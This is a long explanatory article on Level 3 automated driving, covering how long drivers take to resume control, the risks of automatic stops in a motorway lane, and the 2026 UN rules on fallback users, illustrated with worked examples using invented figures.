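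Better automation can make a car safer even if it makes the driver a worse fallback, as some invented figures show. Suppose a system needs its driver once every 1,000 km, and drivers fail one takeover in a hundred. That is one failed takeover per 100,000 km. Engineers then improve the system so that it needs the driver only once every 10,000 km, but drivers get out of practice and now fail one takeover in twenty. Each takeover is now five times as likely to fail, but failures happen half as often, once per 200,000 km. The improvement would do net harm only if drivers failed more than one takeover in ten.

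The conundrum matters more for anyone calculating the risk, because driver reliability measured with one system may not hold for its successor. A manufacturer who combined the new system's rate of takeover requests with the driver failure rate from the old one would predict one failed takeover per million kilometres, and would be wrong by a factor of five.

### Being on call is not keeping watch

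Defenders of Level 3 can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that the driver only has to be receptive to a takeover request, which SAE International does not class as monitoring. Mackworth's half-hour limit applies to people looking for rare signals, so it is a serious problem for Level 2 drivers, who must supervise, but not for Level 3 drivers waiting for a request.

The reply also weakens some of the experimental evidence. The students in the air traffic study got no alarm when the automation missed a conflict, so some of their 12-second delay may have been the time they took to notice it. A takeover request would remove that part of the delay.

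Bainbridge wrote that because people cannot monitor for unlikely faults, an automatic alarm with a sound signal has to do it. She then asked who would notice if the alarm was not working. She also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. For example, a car could steer steadily against a slow puncture, so that the driver feels nothing unusual until the system hands over control, when the car is already hard to handle.

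So the attention problem remains for failures that the system does not detect, because nobody expects a Level 3 driver to check whether the car is driving properly. If a sensor misreads the road and the car keeps driving without detecting the error, it issues no takeover request, and the driver is occupied with something else. Parasuraman's participants missed the most faults under this arrangement.

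An alarm does much less to restore the driver's lost picture of the situation. It can bring the driver's eyes back to the road quickly, but it cannot supply what the driver would have learned by watching. Merat and colleagues propose that a driver is in the loop when controlling the car and monitoring the situation, and on the loop when monitoring while the system drives. Anyone who is not monitoring the situation is out of the loop, even if they are holding the wheel. Monitoring, in this sense, means understanding how the situation will develop, not just looking at it. By that standard, a driver can pass UN Regulation 157's test of attentiveness and still be out of the loop.

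Researchers at carmakers have raised this worry too. Merat and colleagues, who include researchers from BMW, General Motors, Honda, Nissan and Volvo, note that systems that ask only for receptivity deliberately take the driver out of the loop, but that in practice the driver may need to stay on the loop to be receptive to requests at all. If that is true, Level 3 loses its point, because the driver would have to stop reading and supervise, as at Level 2. They raise this only as a possibility, however. They also wrote that there was not yet concrete evidence for the common suggestion that automation compromises drivers' ability to intervene, and they called for studies of whether drivers can safely go from out of the loop to in the loop without first monitoring for a while.

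An alarm does not improve a driver's skill. Trust is more complicated, because the maker of a Level 3 car intends drivers to rely on it, and a driver who ignores the road is not being complacent. Trust does harm at this level if it leads people to sleep, recline the seat, or assume that a takeover request can wait.

### What measurement could show

If the claim that drivers lose their picture of the traffic is right, people who have been watching a film should drive worse just after taking over than people who have been driving all along in the same traffic, even if they respond well within the time budget. The difference should show more in what they do after gripping the wheel, such as changing lanes without checking the mirror or braking too hard, than in how soon they grip it. Longer warnings should help mainly when drivers spend the extra seconds looking at the road. If a warning that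 a car can realistically give removes the difference in driving, the claim fails for driving, even if it holds for control rooms. A small remaining difference would not prove that people cannot serve as a fallback, since it might cause very few crashes.

If the human-factors view is right, an owner who has gone a year without an unplanned takeover request should handle one worse than someone who had several last week. A defender of the standby role can reply that long-standing owners know the car, recognise the signal and are less likely to panic. Simulator sessions with a request every few minutes cannot show which side is right, because trust and skill change over months.

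The conundrum's boldest prediction is that, of two systems that differ only in how often they need help, the more reliable one should have worse takeovers. The air traffic experiment did not test this, because both versions failed equally often and differed in how much of the task they did. A proper test would need drivers who have used each system for a long time, and it would need to record how they drove after taking over as well as how soon they responded.

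## The view that the car must manage without the driver

A third group agrees that people make poor standbys but concludes that a car that lets its driver stop watching the road must be able to reach safety on its own. There is no guarantee that the driver will respond to a takeover request in time, since they may have fainted, fallen asleep or just be slow. A driver who does respond can spare the car a stop on the hard shoulder, but in this group's view nobody's safety should depend on it. In SAE terms, this is an argument for going straight from Level 2 to Level 4.

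Any car approved under UN Regulation 157 must stop by itself if the driver ignores a takeover request. People who hold this third view can therefore argue to defenders of Level 3 that either the automatic stop is safe enough and the car does not need the driver as a fallback, or it is not safe enough and every unanswered request puts people in danger.

A middle position is that an automatic stop, like a reserve parachute, could be too risky for routine use but acceptable as a rare last resort. Whether this is right depends on how dangerous the stop is and how often cars have to make it.

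### Google's employee trials

Google came to the third view after testing a system that relied on the driver to take over. Its self-driving project, which became Waymo in 2016, described the test in its monthly report for October 2015. In the autumn of 2012 the project lent automated Lexus cars to Google employees from outside the team. The volunteers drove to the freeway themselves, settled into a lane and switched the system on for that part of their commute. They signed a promise to pay attention the whole time and be ready to take over at any moment, and they knew a camera was filming them.

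The volunteers liked the cars and found their commutes less tiring, but they stopped paying attention. One man turned round at 65 miles an hour (about 105 km/h) to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. In 2017 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters that volunteers had napped and put on make-up.

Google said that people come to trust the technology very quickly once they see it working, and then find it hard to switch in and out of driving. It also doubted that someone taking back control would understand the surrounding traffic well enough to make the right decision. The project considered ways of keeping drivers engaged, but in the end chose to build cars that would complete the whole trip without human help.

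These trials are weaker evidence against Level 3 than they may seem, because Google gave the volunteers a Level 2 task, supervising the car, which they failed to do. A Level 3 driver only has to take over when the car requests it. Google's account gives no takeover times or count of failed handovers, so it doesn't show how well the volunteers would have responded to such requests. The cars also lacked the driver monitoring that Regulation 157 now requires, which might well have detected the people who were napping.

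The volunteers took only weeks to break the rules they had agreed to, and they did so on camera. That finding does carry over to Level 3, which also has rules, including one against sleeping, that owners will presumably test. Google also had its own reason for leaving the driver out, since a car that needs no driver can work as a taxi and carry people who can't drive.

### Stopping in the lane or reaching the hard shoulder

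Every driver who comes up behind a car stopped in a motorway lane has to notice it in time. A driver approaching at 130 km/h who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², travels 54 metres before the braking starts and another 93 metres before stopping, 147 metres in all. On a straight road with a clear view, most drivers should manage that. But if a van in between swerves out of the lane at the last moment, and the stationary car comes into view only 60 metres ahead, the driver behind has less than six metres left for braking and hits it at about 126 km/h.

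The car is less dangerous while it is slowing down than after it has stopped. It brakes with its hazard lights on, and a driver following two seconds behind who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard will not hit it. Once the car has stopped, each approaching vehicle brings a new risk of collision.

English motorways offer some evidence on the risk of stopping in a traffic lane. On some "smart motorways" the authorities turned the hard shoulder into a traffic lane, so more of the cars that break down stop in traffic. The Department for Transport reviewed the safety record in 2020 and found a higher risk of a moving vehicle hitting a stationary one on these roads than on motorways with a hard shoulder, though in most other respects they were at least as safe. Automatic stops in a traffic lane probably also raise this risk, but the size of the increase may differ because the motorway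 cases were ordinary breakdowns.

Reaching the hard shoulder is harder for the car than stopping in its lane. From 100 km/h in the middle lane of three, a car braking at 4 m/s² stops in about 7 seconds and 97 metres. To reach the hard shoulder, it must first cross the inside lane. If it needs ten seconds to find a gap and five seconds for each of the two sideways moves, the whole manoeuvre takes 27 seconds and about 650 metres, and its sensors must cover the areas beside and behind it for most of that time. A fully working car with a sleeping driver can do this, but one that has just lost a sensor perhaps cannot, and may be safer stopping where it is.

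Pulling over can also do harm. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as an impact from the side and pulled the car over, dragging her about six metres. Cruise recalled the software so that its cars would stay put after a crash of that kind. The right place to stop depends on what has just happened, and the car has to judge that correctly just after something has gone wrong.

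### How often the car stops

The risk per kilometre is a product of three things:

collisions per km = stops per km × vehicles arriving behind each stopped car × chance that each one fails to avoid it

An example with invented figures shows how these factors combine. Suppose 1,200 vehicles an hour use the lane and the car is stopped in it for ten minutes, so 200 vehicles come up behind it. If one in 100,000 approaching vehicles hits the car, one stop in 500 ends in a collision. Suppose also that the system asks for help once every 1,000 km and that drivers fail to answer one request in 100.

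| Who answers the request | Where the car stops | Distance between stops | Stops that end in a collision | Distance between collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver, 99 times in 100 | In the lane | 100,000 km | 1 in 500 | 50 million km |
| Nobody | In the lane | 1,000 km | 1 in 500 | 500,000 km |
| Nobody | On the hard shoulder | 1,000 km | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million km |

In this example a driver who usually answers makes such collisions a hundred times rarer. That answers the dilemma to some extent: an imperfect driver and an imperfect stop can together be much better than either alone. (The sum leaves out crashes that drivers cause by taking over badly, which would count against the first row.)

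The example also shows why letting the driver sleep is not enough to turn a Level 3 system into a Level 4 one. If nothing else changes, the car stops every time it would have requested a takeover. A car that manages without a driver has to need help far less often or stop in much better places. This is easy in some cases, such as when the motorway ends and a Level 4 car that can also handle the slip road could leave and park.

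Real-world figures for the distance between stops, and for the share of stops that end in a collision, would resolve much of the question, but the UN rules adopted in June 2026 may not produce all of them. In April 2026 SAE International proposed new wording for the guidance on reporting incidents. According to SAE's rationale, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, makers need not report a completed stop merely because the car stopped in an unsafe place, and they need not report conflicts with other traffic during a stop that the car completes. The reporting scheme that GlobalAutoRegs describes does cover collisions after a car goes on sale, so regulators might learn of those collisions but not of near misses.

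### When the fault is in the car itself

A car that must manage without the driver has to do so even when part of it breaks. Engineers therefore give it two power supplies, two ways of braking and two ways of steering, so that the second of each can bring the car to rest if the first fails. Level 3 cars can have this duplication as well as driverless ones. Mercedes-Benz built duplicate steering, braking and power into Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system.

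Duplication protects extremely well against independent failures but hardly at all against failures with a shared cause. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a car has two braking circuits and each fails once in 10,000 hours. One or the other then fails about every 5,000 hours. If the car needs 20 seconds to stop, the chance that the second circuit also fails in that time is about one in 1.8 million, so the car would lose both about once in nine billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred disables both circuits together, because of water in a shared connector or a mistake in shared software, for example, the car loses both about once in 500,000 hours, which is 18,000 times as often.

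The failures that remain after duplication mostly have a common cause, and a driver could still be of some use in these cases. A brake pedal with a direct hydraulic connection works even if every computer in the car has crashed. But if a failure disables both the system and its backup, nothing steers the car while the driver puts down a book, so the driver would have to react fastest when there is the least warning. The third view has no complete answer to such failures either, since its supporters can only make them rarer.

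Driverless taxis, the main working example of cars that manage without a driver, still sometimes rely on human staff. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but the company says they sometimes send its staff a request to confirm. That day, it says, so many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late, and the delays added to the congestion.

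Governments have begun to look at this dependence. A British paper of October 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person supplies information while the system keeps driving, from remote driving, in which the person drives. It suggests that new requirements may be needed for what a car does when expected remote support does not arrive. The European Commission has proposed that manufacturers have a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. A privately owned car that stops itself on a motorway at night raises the same problem, except that the person who could move it may be asleep inside.

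### Cars with and without a fallback user in the 2026 UN rules

The rules that the World Forum adopted on 24 June 2026 allow both kinds of car. They consist of two parallel texts, one of which, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that use type approval and is not yet in force. The other is a global technical regulation, which twelve parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, established by consensus. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

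A global technical regulation does not bind carmakers directly. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each party is expected to start its own process for bringing all or part of the text into national law. A party that decides it cannot do so tells the others why in writing.

The drafting papers divide automated driving features into two types. ADSF-1 features, which correspond roughly to Level 3, can transfer control to a fallback user, as GlobalAutoRegs' summaries show. ADSF-2 features, which correspond roughly to Level 4, must complete their task without one. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary on the wiki NewlyPossible.org, the texts require the fallback user to be inside the vehicle, correctly seated and able to take over, so a remote operator cannot fill the role. The fallback user must also be touching the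 steering control before the system finishes switching off.

The new rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" for the state that the car reaches after an automatic stop. In the final changes to the texts, the drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term is more cautious, since a car stopped in the middle lane with its hazard lights on is still at more than minimal risk.

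The rules set out when a car must reach this condition but not how it gets there or where it stops, according to a draft text summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Where it stops is the question that matters most for the third view. The drafters expect the car to be at a standstill with its parking brake on, perhaps with hazard lights. Their examples of stopping places are the lane, the shoulder, somewhere off the highway, and the nearest parking spot. The invented figures above suggest that the risk could differ enormously between the lane and the nearest parking spot.

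The drafters also have not settled whether a car without a fallback user should have to stop in a better place than a car with one. In April 2026 they recommended leaving out an explanation of the relevant paragraph because the working group had not fully explored the differences between the two types. The guidance is still a draft, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for its adoption.

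Much will therefore depend on each maker's safety case, the documented argument that its system is safe. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments* (2026) records that Japan's representative told the World Forum the new rules rely more on the safety case, audits of how the maker manages safety, and monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail tests. Each maker can choose the best way for its car to stop, but the approval authority has to judge whether stopping in a live lane is good enough without a numerical limit in the regulation.

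For cars that do rely on a person, the draft guidance goes further than Regulation 157. Makers should test with people whose skills and behaviour reflect those of the expected users, not only with engineers. The guidance also encourages makers to justify the number of participants statistically. However, earlier wording on user numbers and sample sizes was removed from a separate paragraph on tests of the fallback response.

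In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a safety campaign group, proposed changes that would bring the rules closer to the third view. GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal among the papers for a working group session in Sydney. Under the proposal, if there is too little time for a handover, the system would have to stop the car automatically without trying one. During a handover, the system would keep the car under safe control, hand over control gradually as the person takes over, and take full control again if the person drives unsafely. If the time for the handover runs out and the person is not suitably engaged, the system would have to call off the handover and stop the car.

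The last proposal matters most here. It would keep the standby driver as the fallback for events that can wait, but not for emergencies. This would settle much of the disagreement between the first view and the third, because supporters of both already agree that a car should not hand an emergency to someone who is reading. However, the proposals are only change requests, and five parties saw a need for them, which suggests that the adopted text does not make these duties clear enough.

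Another proposal concerns cars that need no driver. A reader could take the present text to mean that the system must begin handing over control whenever a passenger asks to drive. Under the proposal, the system would do so only if it determined that the passenger was available to drive, by the same test that applies to a fallback user. Handovers can therefore go wrong in a Level 4 car too, but the car does not have to complete one and can keep driving itself if the passenger is sleepy.

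China has stricter rules on how the car stops. Its mandatory standard requires a Level 3 system to be able to change lanes during its minimum risk manoeuvre if the fallback user does not take over, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Who is selling Level 3 and who has stopped

Mercedes-Benz and BMW, the first carmakers to sell Level 3 in Europe, both left it out of their new flagship models in 2026. Mercedes-Benz had received the first approval under Regulation 157 in December 2021, and BMW had followed with a system for its 7 Series in 2024. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, presented a Level 3 system in February 2025 but shelved it before it went on sale.

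The stated reasons for this were cost, narrow use and weak demand, and they do not show that the market rejected the standby driver. BMW's system cost about 6,000 euros and worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h, so buyers were paying to be able to look away in traffic jams. Mercedes-Benz later raised its limit in Germany to 95 km/h, but at that speed the car had to be in the right-hand lane and following another vehicle. A good Level 2 system costs less and works on far more roads, although the driver has to keep watching.

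Stellantis told Reuters in August 2025 that the technology was ready to deploy but that demand for it was limited. Reuters's sources also mentioned high costs and technological challenges. The phrase "technological challenges" is broad enough to include trouble with handovers, but it is not evidence of such trouble.

None of these reasons shows that drivers failed to take over. Customers might refuse to pay 6,000 euros for a system even if its handovers worked perfectly. Cost is partly connected to safety, though. A maker cannot count on an instant human response, so it has to fit duplicate brakes, steering and power supplies, which are expensive. If the third view is right that the car must do nearly everything alone, a Level 3 maker pays for much of the hardware of a Level 4 car but sells a product that still needs its driver. That would be a good commercial reason to give up Level 3 even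 if every driver answered every request.

Other companies are going ahead with Level 3 driving. In December 2025 China's industry ministry issued its first Level 3 permits, which cover two cars on specified roads. The permit for Changan's car covers congested traffic at up to 50 km/h, and the one for the car from BAIC's Arcfox brand allows up to 80 km/h. Volkswagen is pursuing eyes-off driving in China. General Motors, which stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, announced in October 2025 that it would offer eyes-off driving from 2028, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. Mercedes-Benz had set a target of Level 3 driving at 130 km/h by the end of the decade.

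These launches are no better as evidence than the withdrawals. A permit for 50 km/h in a traffic jam covers the conditions in which an automatic stop is least dangerous, because the cars behind are moving slowly and their drivers already expect to stop. Motorway speed is the real test of whether to rely on the driver or do without one, but few of these systems have yet operated at that speed.

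## How long do drivers take to resume control?

In a typical experiment, drivers first brake or steer two to three seconds after the takeover request. UN Regulation 157 requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts to stop by itself. The experiments don't show that ten seconds is enough for all drivers, because participants in many of them were hurried and the results tend to be reported as averages, which don't show how long the slowest drivers need.

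### The average across 129 studies

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. Its search covered theses, posters and conference papers as well as journal articles, and nearly all the studies date from 2015 or later.

Qualifying studies involved a car driving itself at Level 2 or above, with the driver's hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. The driver then had to take over by braking, steering or pressing a button, in response to either a takeover request or a critical event on the road. The team excluded studies in which the request and the event came at different moments, because nobody could tell which one the driver had responded to. Studies also had to report the mean or median time from the start of the request or event to the driver's intervention, and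 be in English or German.

These rules are a little looser than the usual definition of takeover time because they count pressing a button, which is not a driving input. They also let in some experiments in which the driver was supposed to be supervising or the car issued no takeover request. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers in each experimental condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Individual drivers must have varied even more. The range is wide partly because the tasks had little in common. In one experiment, people took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign. The longest average came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds.

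Zhang and colleagues analysed the times in three ways. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as driving with and without a phone in hand. This is the best way to isolate a cause, but each comparison uses only 4 to 17 studies. They also correlated the average times with 18 features of the experiments. This uses far more data but can mislead, because experiments that differ in one feature usually differ in others too. Finally, they built a statistical model that estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant, and accounts for some studies having slower times overall.

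### What makes drivers slower or quicker

The table gives the main results from the comparisons within experiments and from the combined model. The model's changes are relative to its baseline estimate of 2.15 seconds. That baseline is for a Level 3 driver who is looking at something fixed in the car, has no other traffic to consider and receives an urgent request with a sound.

| Circumstance | Change within experiments | Change in the combined model |
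|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget, or low urgency | 1.35 s slower | 1.28 s slower |
| Device in the driver's hand | 1.33 s slower | 0.56 s slower |
| Visual task with the hands free | 0.29 s slower | 0.20 s slower |
| Other traffic to consider | 0.49 s slower | 0.43 s slower |
| Request with a sound | 1.41 s quicker than a visual signal alone | 0.51 s quicker |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s quicker | Not in the model |

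The comparisons for traffic and sound rest on five or fewer studies each, so their exact size is uncertain.

Holding a device delays takeover much more than looking at one. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, drivers needed more time to move their arms from the task to the controls than to notice and process the signal. The researchers recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if takeovers can be urgent, and suggest a mounted or head-up display as safer. Regulation 157 does roughly the reverse, because it removes films from the car's own screens but does not make the driver put down a phone.

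The regulation does better on alerts, because the sound or vibration it requires already gives approved cars most of the available gain in takeover speed. Warnings that also indicate where the hazard is did not make drivers take over faster, although they might help them drive better afterwards. Zhang and colleagues concluded that new kinds of alerts would do little to speed up takeovers, and that effort is better spent on preparing and training drivers.

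Earlier exposure makes the published average takeover times shorter than they should be. Drivers took over about a second sooner the second time, and about half a second sooner when they could predict the request, for instance from the weather or a regular schedule. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the times come from drivers who had practised a few minutes before. Participants also know they are in an experiment, as Martens and Zhang (2020) note in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, and can guess that something will happen, unlike an owner who has gone months without a request.

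The effects multiply in the model, so they can add up to a lot. For a driver who is holding a phone, has traffic to consider and is under no great time pressure, the estimate is

2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 × 1.59 ≈ 5.2 seconds

That is nearly twice the headline average of 2.72 seconds, and it describes an ordinary Level 3 journey rather well.

Age had no consistent effect. Older people process information more slowly, but they may also drive more cautiously and get less absorbed in other tasks. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list in their review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61. Another experiment in the review found no significant difference between age groups.

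Liang and colleagues count 23 influences on takeover time, many of them interconnected. They offer no new average and conclude that researchers have not agreed on a figure that applies to every situation.

Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis have since carried out a meta-regression of 51 studies to estimate how takeover time varies with the features of each study. According to a summary by NRSO, the road safety observatory of the National Technical University of Athens, they found, like Zhang and colleagues, that drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time to do so. Takeover time rose by about 1.8% for each extra second of time budget. On that estimate, drivers with ten seconds would take about 13% longer than drivers with three.

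The two analyses disagree about traffic and urgency. In the Athens work, takeover times were about 11% shorter with each step up in traffic and about 37% longer when requests were urgent. Sekadakis and Yannis suggest that busy traffic keeps drivers more attentive. That may be true, but comparisons between studies can easily pick up other differences in how the experiments were set up. A more convincing, direct test comes from an experiment on Liang and colleagues' list, in which younger drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, with the same kind of alert and the same high urgency. The findings of Zhang and colleagues, which include comparisons within experiments, seem the safer guide on both points.

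### Why drivers respond faster when time is short

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of urgency with a distinction that the psychologist Heikki Summala drew for braking in ordinary driving. How soon people act depends on how fast they can act and on whether they see any need to hurry. Drivers check their mirrors and adjust the seat before taking over if they have time, but not if they are about to hit something.

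How soon a driver brakes also depends on what they see. As the driver approaches a stationary car, its image grows at an increasing rate. Researchers call this looming and measure it as the closing speed divided by the remaining distance. Seven seconds from impact, the image is growing by about 14% a second, and three seconds from impact by about 33%. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite several studies of real rear-end conflicts in which looming explained the start of braking better than any fixed reaction time. In some of these accounts, the driver accumulates evidence of danger and brakes when there is enough, which happens sooner if the danger is closer.

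Liang and colleagues list six experiments that tested more than one time budget and reported an average takeover time for each:

| Speed | Time budgets | Average takeover times |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s |
| 64 km/h | 5, 8 and 10 s | 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 s |
| 72 km/h | 4.5 and 7.5 s | 2.07 and 1.91 s |
| 97 km/h | 4 and 7 s | 1.75 and 1.79 s |
| 110 km/h | 4 and 8 s | 2.28 and 2.80 s |
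| 120 km/h | 5 and 7 s | 2.10 and 2.89 s |

In four of the six, drivers were clearly slower when they had more time, but they used only a small part of the extra time. In the experiment at 60 km/h, raising the time budget from 3 to 11 seconds delayed drivers' first input by 1.4 seconds, so the time left after that input rose from about 0.9 to 7.5 seconds.

When drivers have five seconds to take over and do so in two, the result shows how quickly they act under pressure, but they may not yet have understood the road situation. A carmaker that planned for two seconds would be assuming that the driver is rushing. Slow times can also mislead, because a driver who takes nine seconds when thirty are available may have been able to take over in four.

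There is also a limit to how much time pressure can speed up a takeover. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Eriksson, 2017) describes an experiment by Payre and others in which drivers had two seconds' notice of one emergency. They took 4.3 seconds on average to resume control, more than twice the time available. With thirty seconds' notice, the averages were 8.7 and 6.8 seconds.

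### Takeovers without a deadline

Most Level 3 handovers should be routine, such as at the end of a motorway, but researchers have mostly studied emergencies. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control without time pressure.

Researchers put 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a University of Southampton driving simulator built around a real Jaguar. The simulated car drove itself at 70 mph (113 km/h) along a three-lane motorway in moderate traffic. On one drive the participants read *National Geographic* while the system drove, and on another they had nothing else to do. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a recorded voice and a symbol on the instrument panel prompted them to resume control or hand it back, resulting in about a dozen takeovers per drive. The researchers told them to comply only when they felt it was safe.

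| | Without reading | While reading |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.57 s | 6.06 s |
| Shortest | 1.98 s | 3.18 s |
| Longest | 25.75 s | 20.99 s |

Timing stopped when the driver pressed a button on a touch screen in the centre of the car, so these are not takeover times in the usual sense. Finding the button may have added some time. Even so, the medians are well above the 2.47 seconds that Eriksson and Stanton calculated from 25 earlier papers.

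The longest takeover time came from a drive without reading, so reading a magazine can't have caused it. Perhaps that driver was waiting for a gap in the traffic or saw no reason to hurry. Waiting had no consequences, and the results don't distinguish slow drivers from those who chose to wait. They do show that drivers left to themselves sometimes take much longer than ten seconds to resume control, even with a lot of recent practice.

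Stanton concluded that designers should accommodate the full range of takeover times, not just the mean or median. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson also warns against using a time budget taken from emergency studies. Seven seconds might be enough to avoid a crash, but only seven seconds' notice of an ordinary motorway exit could make drivers swerve or brake hard unnecessarily.

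Eriksson then repeated the test on real motorways, with 12 drivers in a Tesla Model S. The median takeover time fell to 3.08 seconds, but the slowest was still 15.41 seconds. The median probably fell because the drivers could take over by steering, braking or pushing a stalk instead of finding a button on a screen, they all had extra driver training, and the risk was real. They were also supervising a Level 2 system with a safety driver beside them, so they had far less to catch up on than somebody reading a magazine.

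Professional test drivers are even quicker. Eriksson cites a Google figure of 0.84 seconds, averaged over 272 failures of its prototypes on public roads. These drivers were paid to watch for failures, so their times are almost no guide to how quickly owners would take over while looking at something else.

Larger datasets from real roads do not yet show how long drivers take to resume control. Wang and Zhou gathered 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems, but many of those drivers took over without being asked, so there is no request from which to time their response.

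### Why the average misleads

When drivers take longer on average to resume control, their individual times also vary more. Across 397 of the conditions that Zhang and colleagues collected, the mean takeover time had a correlation of 0.82 with the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual times vary (1 would be a perfect correlation). Anything that slows the typical driver by a second is therefore likely to slow the slowest drivers by much more.

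The distribution of takeover times is also lopsided. Nobody can respond in less than a fraction of a second, but there is no such limit on how long a driver can take, so most times cluster at the low end and a few are much longer. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow the ordinary bell curve, has this shape.

The following example is illustrative, and its figures do not come from any one experiment. Suppose that takeover times are lognormal and that their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5. With a median of 3 seconds, about two-thirds of drivers then respond between 1.8 and 4.9 seconds after the request. The share who take longer than ten seconds is

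1 − Φ(ln(10 ÷ median) ÷ 0.5)

where Φ is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. For a median of 3 seconds, ten seconds is 2.41 standard deviations out, and about 0.8% of drivers are slower than that.

| Median | Mean | Slower than 7 s | Slower than 10 s | Slower than 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 3.4 s | 4.5% | 0.8% | 0.06% |
| 4.5 s | 5.1 s | 19% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
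| 6 s | 6.8 s | 38% | 15% | 3.3% |

When the median takeover time rises from 3 to 4.5 seconds, the typical driver still responds well within the ten seconds. But the share of drivers who respond too late rises almost sevenfold, from 0.8% to 5.5%.

A log standard deviation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess. Zhang and colleagues calculated from 14 studies that the mean takeover time is typically about 1.123 times the median, and a lognormal distribution with that ratio has a log standard deviation of about 0.48. However, the share of late responses is very sensitive to this number. If the median stays at 3 seconds, raising the log standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the share of responses slower than ten seconds seventeenfold, from 0.13% to 2.2%.

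Real takeover times may have an even longer tail than the lognormal curve. When drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study were not reading, the middle half of their times spanned only 1.63 seconds. A lognormal curve narrow enough to fit that middle half would make a time of 25.75 seconds practically impossible, yet one of roughly 300 takeovers took that long.

Experiments with short time budgets cannot capture this tail, because a simulated car that reaches the obstacle after seven seconds leaves no chance to record a takeover time of twelve. Of the 520 averages in the meta-analysis, 295 came from urgent conditions, in which a collision was at most eight seconds away or participants were told to react as fast as possible. Zhang and colleagues add that participants who never responded were left out of the reported averages, so if 19 people take three seconds each and the twentieth does nothing,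 the published mean is three seconds.

The slowest takeovers matter most for safety because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, collisions come from the extreme times. The cause of an extreme time may be something that rarely occurs in a short experiment, such as a driver falling asleep. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis cannot be used to estimate crash likelihood or set a safe time budget. Wang and Zhou cite a 2019 review which found that most researchers were still reporting averages. Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing the time of every takeover, which would take little effort and help a great deal.

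### Whether ten seconds is enough

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to make a first input if they are awake and get a clear, audible request. In one experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, drivers had ten seconds to respond at 100 km/h, and every recorded time fell between 1.4 and 6.7 seconds. In an earlier review of 17 studies, Walch and others also judged ten seconds adequate, but said this depends on the driver's state and the circumstances.

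The time budgets other researchers recommend range from 5 to 15 seconds in Liang and colleagues' list, partly because the researchers tested different situations and judged success by different measures. Liang and colleagues also calculate that the recommended budgets leave drivers about six seconds, on average, after their first input. With a ten-second budget, a driver who responds in 2.7 seconds has 7.3 seconds left, while one who takes 6.06 seconds, the median for the magazine readers in Southampton, has 3.94.

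The Southampton drivers had no time limit, whereas an approved car escalates its warning, which should make drivers respond faster. The share of Southampton drivers who took more than ten seconds is therefore not a good estimate of how many would miss a ten-second limit in an approved car. The published studies don't show exactly how many would still be late. For alert drivers on routine journeys, somewhere between a few in a thousand and a few in a hundred seems plausible, though the figure for a particular car could lie outside that range.

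A late response to a planned event is not in itself dangerous, because the driver can still take over while the car brakes to a stop, which takes about nine seconds from 130 km/h. In the illustrative example with a median of 4.5 seconds, 5.5% of drivers would let the automatic stop begin, but only about 0.2% would let the car come to a standstill. If the system issues a takeover request once every 1,000 km, it would begin an automatic stop about every 18,000 km and complete one about every 500,000 km. Slow responses would therefore mostly cause cars to brake unexpectedly on motorways, and less often to stop there.

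Drivers who respond late but within the limit also have some time to spare. Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h issues its request 524 metres before a motorway exit, the latest point permitted, and the driver takes over after nine seconds. The exit is still about 200 metres, or five and a half seconds, away. That is enough time to settle into driving, but perhaps not to change lanes in heavy traffic.

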